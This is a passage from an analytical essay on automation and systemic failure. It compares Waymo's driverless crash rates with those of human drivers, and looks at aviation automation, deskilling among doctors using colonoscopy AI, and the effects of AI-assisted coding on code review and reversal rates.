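Publicity also biases the counts in both directions. An agent deleting a database is more newsworthy than a contractor doing so, which inflates AI's share of the incidents that reach the news. A company whose coding agent causes a brief failure may call it a software bug, which lowers that share. The second bias is probably stronger for small failures, since few outsiders can tell whether an agent wrote the faulty code, and weaker for failures as large as Microsoft's, where customers demand an explanation.

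Aviation and medicine have staff report near-misses as well as accidents. A similar register for AI would list each time a person or another program stopped an agent from doing something harmful, along with how many actions the agents took and what the operator had expected to go wrong. An analyst could then tell whether the failure rate was rising or the agents were just being used more, and which failures the operator had not expected.

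## Where the effect of automation on failure has been measured

Researchers can compare incidents with usage for self-driving vehicles, unlike for most AI agents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the number of incidents in a public database rose slightly from month to month, while the rate per mile driven fell slightly. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the rate is rough because the incidents came from many places but the mileage came only from California.

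Better data now exist, with crashes and mileage from the same places and a record of how often people crash there.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The best independent check of their safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. The preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same areas and years.

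| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60–75%) |
| With an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower (68–89%) |

Waymo's figures come from 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

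The main difficulty was deciding what to count. Companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident. They counted 64 of the 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars. Counting all 372 would have given 7.4 incidents per million miles, nearly twice the human rate, so the overall result depends heavily on their judgement.

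The study contains a partial check on that judgement. Across all companies, the police were involved in 68% of the crashes the researchers considered reportable, 42% of those they considered possibly reportable and 16% of the rest. That is about 180 crashes in total, close to the 159 the researchers counted as reportable or possibly reportable. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its crash rate would still be 64% below the human rate.

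Waymo's more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. They show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, assuming the human rate is exact. The same calculation gives a range of 79% to 85% for crashes with any injury.

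The choice of human benchmark matters more than these intervals suggest. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use the IIHS figure of 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most and adds an estimate of unreported injuries. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and counts only crashes in police records. In a deliberately harsh comparison, Waymo's own injury rate for all its cities, 0.67, is still 55% below the lower IIHS benchmark of 1.49.

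Peer-reviewed work supports the direction of the result, though Waymo's own researchers did much of it. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent than with human drivers, and injury crashes at intersections were 96% less frequent.

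Newer cars also have better safety equipment, which could explain part of the difference. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re tested this in a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. The age of the car therefore explains very little of the difference.

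### What the crash rates leave out

None of these comparisons includes motorways, and the cities have almost no snow. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people were at risk. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag opens, which happens whether or not anyone is in the car, have fallen by about as much as injuries. This is a good answer, although it doesn't show that the two reductions are exactly equal.

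Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS data were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have a 33% chance of driving 50 million miles without one, so Waymo's 50 million miles without a fatal crash are weak evidence about its risk of causing deaths.

The results also apply only to Waymo. American law requires operators to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage for a comparison, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). General Motors' Cruise had 41 reportable crashes in driverless operation before it stopped in October 2023, but the researchers could not calculate its crash rate. A company with a bad rate has little reason to volunteer its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of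 crash types across every company that reports, but that can't show whether any of them crashes less often than people do.

Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that crash rates leave out other dangers, such as cars passing stopped school buses or blocking emergency vehicles. The most important example for systemic fragility is a failure in which many cars stopped but few, if any, crashed.

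On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo told California's regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person at a remote centre to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

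A modest overload can cause long delays. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 18 requests a minute, cars seldom wait long. At 25, the queue grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next one will wait 15 minutes. Each car behaves as cautiously as its designers intended, and testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal the problem.

The same overload delayed help for the emergency services. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, reports that Waymo acknowledged its hotline for them had been slow to answer. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company admitted to a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. Waymo's crash statistics would include a stalled car only if another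 vehicle hit it.

Driverless cars have had other failures of this kind. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove onto flooded roads in May, and that at least a hundred taxis from the Chinese company Baidu had stopped abruptly in traffic a month earlier. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets. Shared software makes such failures possible, but it also lets the company take every car off the road within hours, which nobody can do with human drivers who misjudge floods.

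Driverless cars therefore seem to have made individual crashes rarer while adding a new way for hundreds of vehicles to fail together. So far, the crashes they avoid have mattered far more than the traffic jams. That could change if a shared fault made many cars do something more dangerous than stop.

### Flying with more automation

Aviation has a much longer record. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, 2024) estimates the risk that a passenger who boards a commercial flight will die in an accident or attack. The risk fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 7.9 million in 2008–17 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement. Over the same period, computers took over most of the routine work of flying an airliner.

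Automation can't account for all of the fall in accidents, because engines, weather forecasts, training and air traffic control also improved. But the record shows that giving computers more control over a dangerous system doesn't always make accidents more common. Some of the automation clearly made flying safer, such as the systems that warn pilots when they are about to fly into a mountain.

Automation also brought new kinds of accident. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 was too high as it approached San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot chose an autopilot mode that he expected to help the aircraft descend, but it began to climb towards an altitude the crew had set earlier. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the engine controls back to idle. In that mode, this made the automatic throttle stop controlling the speed, but he believed it would still keep the aircraft fast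 enough, as it usually did.

The plane's speed fell to about 103 knots, when it should have been 137. The crew noticed too late, and the tail struck the sea wall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The automatic throttle had worked as its designers intended, so testing for broken parts would not have revealed the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the crew had relied too much on automation they did not fully understand. It also found that the airline had discouraged pilots from flying by hand on ordinary flights.

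### Practice that automation takes away

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this problem thirty years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave the parts they don't know how to automate to people. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

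People are bad at monitoring a machine that almost never goes wrong, because they can't concentrate on it for long. Taking over when it fails needs more skill than the original job, since the machine tends to fail in unusual situations. Yet the operator has had less practice, because the machine does the ordinary work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

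If her argument is right, people will get worse at a task after a machine begins to help them with it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspected growths on the video as the doctor works.

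Four clinics introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
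| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points between the first two rows has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in patients' age, sex and other characteristics.

This was an observational study, so something else may have changed when the AI arrived. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first, and hurried doctors may miss more. The last row of the table strengthens this objection, because the detection rate with AI was also lower than before the clinics had it, whereas randomised trials have generally found that such AI raises the rate. A heavier workload or healthier patients would explain why both rates were low, but so could a loss of skill, if it affected the doctors even when the AI was on. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to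 lose a skill, although they could quickly get used to relying on the AI to point out polyps.

Even if the loss is real, the AI could still be worth having. Suppose doctors at a clinic find an adenoma in 28% of patients before adopting AI, and afterwards in 34% when the AI is working and 22% when it isn't. The clinic finds adenomas in more patients than before if the AI is available for more than half of them. If it is available for 99%, the average is 33.9%. The loss falls entirely on patients examined during an outage, and if all clinics use the same supplier, one outage can affect them all at once.

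A clinic could try to preserve the skill by showing doctors the AI's marks only after they have looked for themselves. That would take longer, and the Polish study did not test it. Airlines already do something similar by making pilots practise rare emergencies in simulators.

### More changes and more reversals

The closest evidence on today's language models comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that wanted them to double their output with AI. Developers submit work as pull requests, proposed changes that someone normally reviews before merging into the program. If a merged change causes a problem, a developer can revert it.

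At the level of AI use the company reached in April 2026, each developer submitted about 1.8 times as many pull requests. The share that developers merged stayed about the same, as did the share that reversed earlier changes. This suggests that greater AI use did not make changes more likely to need undoing.

Even so, if the rate stays constant, people have to deal with more reversals as the number of pull requests grows. He and colleagues estimate that reversals per developer rose by 40%, more slowly than pull requests did, which implies that the rate per pull request fell by 22%.

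The difference in rates is much larger in driving than in software. If Waymo's injury rate really is 82% below the rate for human drivers, people could travel more than five times as far in its cars before injuries exceeded the total with human drivers. In software, a 22% lower rate offsets only a 28% increase in volume.

Reversals are also a crude measure of quality. Developers often fix a bad change with another change instead of reverting it, and some defects have no effect for months, like the one behind Microsoft's November outage. Splitting one change into two smaller ones can halve the reversal rate without improving the program. As He and colleagues caution, the company's developers may also have used AI mainly for safer changes.

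How the company kept up is more worrying than the reversal rate. Human reviewers did not get faster, and AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Late in the study, the company began letting AI review and approve many changes. A steady merge rate means less after that, because the standard for merging may have changed.

Human review has also weakened elsewhere, though less clearly than it first appears. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. Weighting the results by contributor removed the difference, so a few very active people probably account for it.

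Among developers who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before they had these tools, so part of the difference between them and other developers comes from who they are or what they work on. In projects that were active throughout, the rate fell to about 40%. This drop is smaller, but it is less likely to come from a change in which projects were counted.

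DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software professionals. In its 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% fall in the stability of software delivery, which reflects how often a release fails and needs urgent repair. Delivery was also slightly slower. In the 2025 survey, teams that used more AI delivered software faster, but their delivery was still less stable.

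These are correlations between survey answers, and pressure may lead teams both to adopt AI and to release unstable software. But DORA asks about failures after release, many of which don't lead to reversals. A company's reversal rate can therefore stay flat while failures in use increase. Neither study shows how much harm those failures did.

### The conditions behind the good records

Waymo's cars and modern airliners do narrow jobs, which their operators expand in stages. Both also have some spare time or capacity to deal with a fault, and a fallback that usually works. General-purpose agents have these advantages only if their users provide them.

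| Condition | Driverless taxis and airliners | General-purpose agents |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Driving in chosen cities, or flying approved types of aircraft | Almost anything a person can do on a computer |
| Staged release | New cities or aircraft one at a time, after testing | A new model or default can reach most customers within days |
| Mandatory reporting | Crashes, including many minor ones | Mostly grave incidents, in a few jurisdictions |
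| Slack | Distance between vehicles, spare fuel, time to stop | Depends on whether actions wait for approval |
| Working fallback | Stopping safely, remote staff, trained pilots | Depends on whether staff can still do the work |

If a company limited an agent to a narrow job, such as handling refunds below €50, and left larger payments to a person, it would have much of what made the cars safe. It would have almost none of that if it gave the same model access to its email, code and bank account. Jackson expects accidents with AI to become normal partly because agents act quickly within systems that already have little slack.

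Reporting is harder for one company to provide alone. Laws in the European Union and California require developers of the most advanced models to report the most serious incidents, but an agent wrongly cancelling 200 hotel bookings would probably not qualify. Even in driving, where reporting is mandatory, the comparison with human drivers was possible only because Waymo voluntarily disclosed its mileage.

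The San Francisco blackout shows that a fallback shared by many systems also needs enough capacity to serve all of them at once. A bank with 500 agents might have ten employees who take over difficult cases. Ten may be enough on an ordinary day, but not when a faulty update leaves every agent needing help at once. The employees would also need regular practice at the work, for the reasons Bainbridge gives.

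Frequent model changes make it hard to know whether a good record still applies. If failures are independent and each action fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n actions is about e^(−np), which is 5% when np is 3. A run of n actions without a failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/n.

Waymo also changes its software, but its fleet drives enough miles to check the results quickly. Human drivers in its benchmark have 0.21 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per million miles, so about 14 million miles without such a crash would show that a new version was doing better than those drivers. Waymo's fleet drove 51 million miles between April and June 2026, so it could complete this test in less than a month.

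Suppose a firm's agent takes 1,000 important actions a month and its model changes every three months. Even if none of them fail, the firm can show only that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 before it has to start again. If a hundred firms used the model for the same kind of work and pooled their records, they could show a rate below one in 100,000 in the same three months. Without pooled records, each firm has to assume that the new model fails no more often than the old one, and in the same ways.
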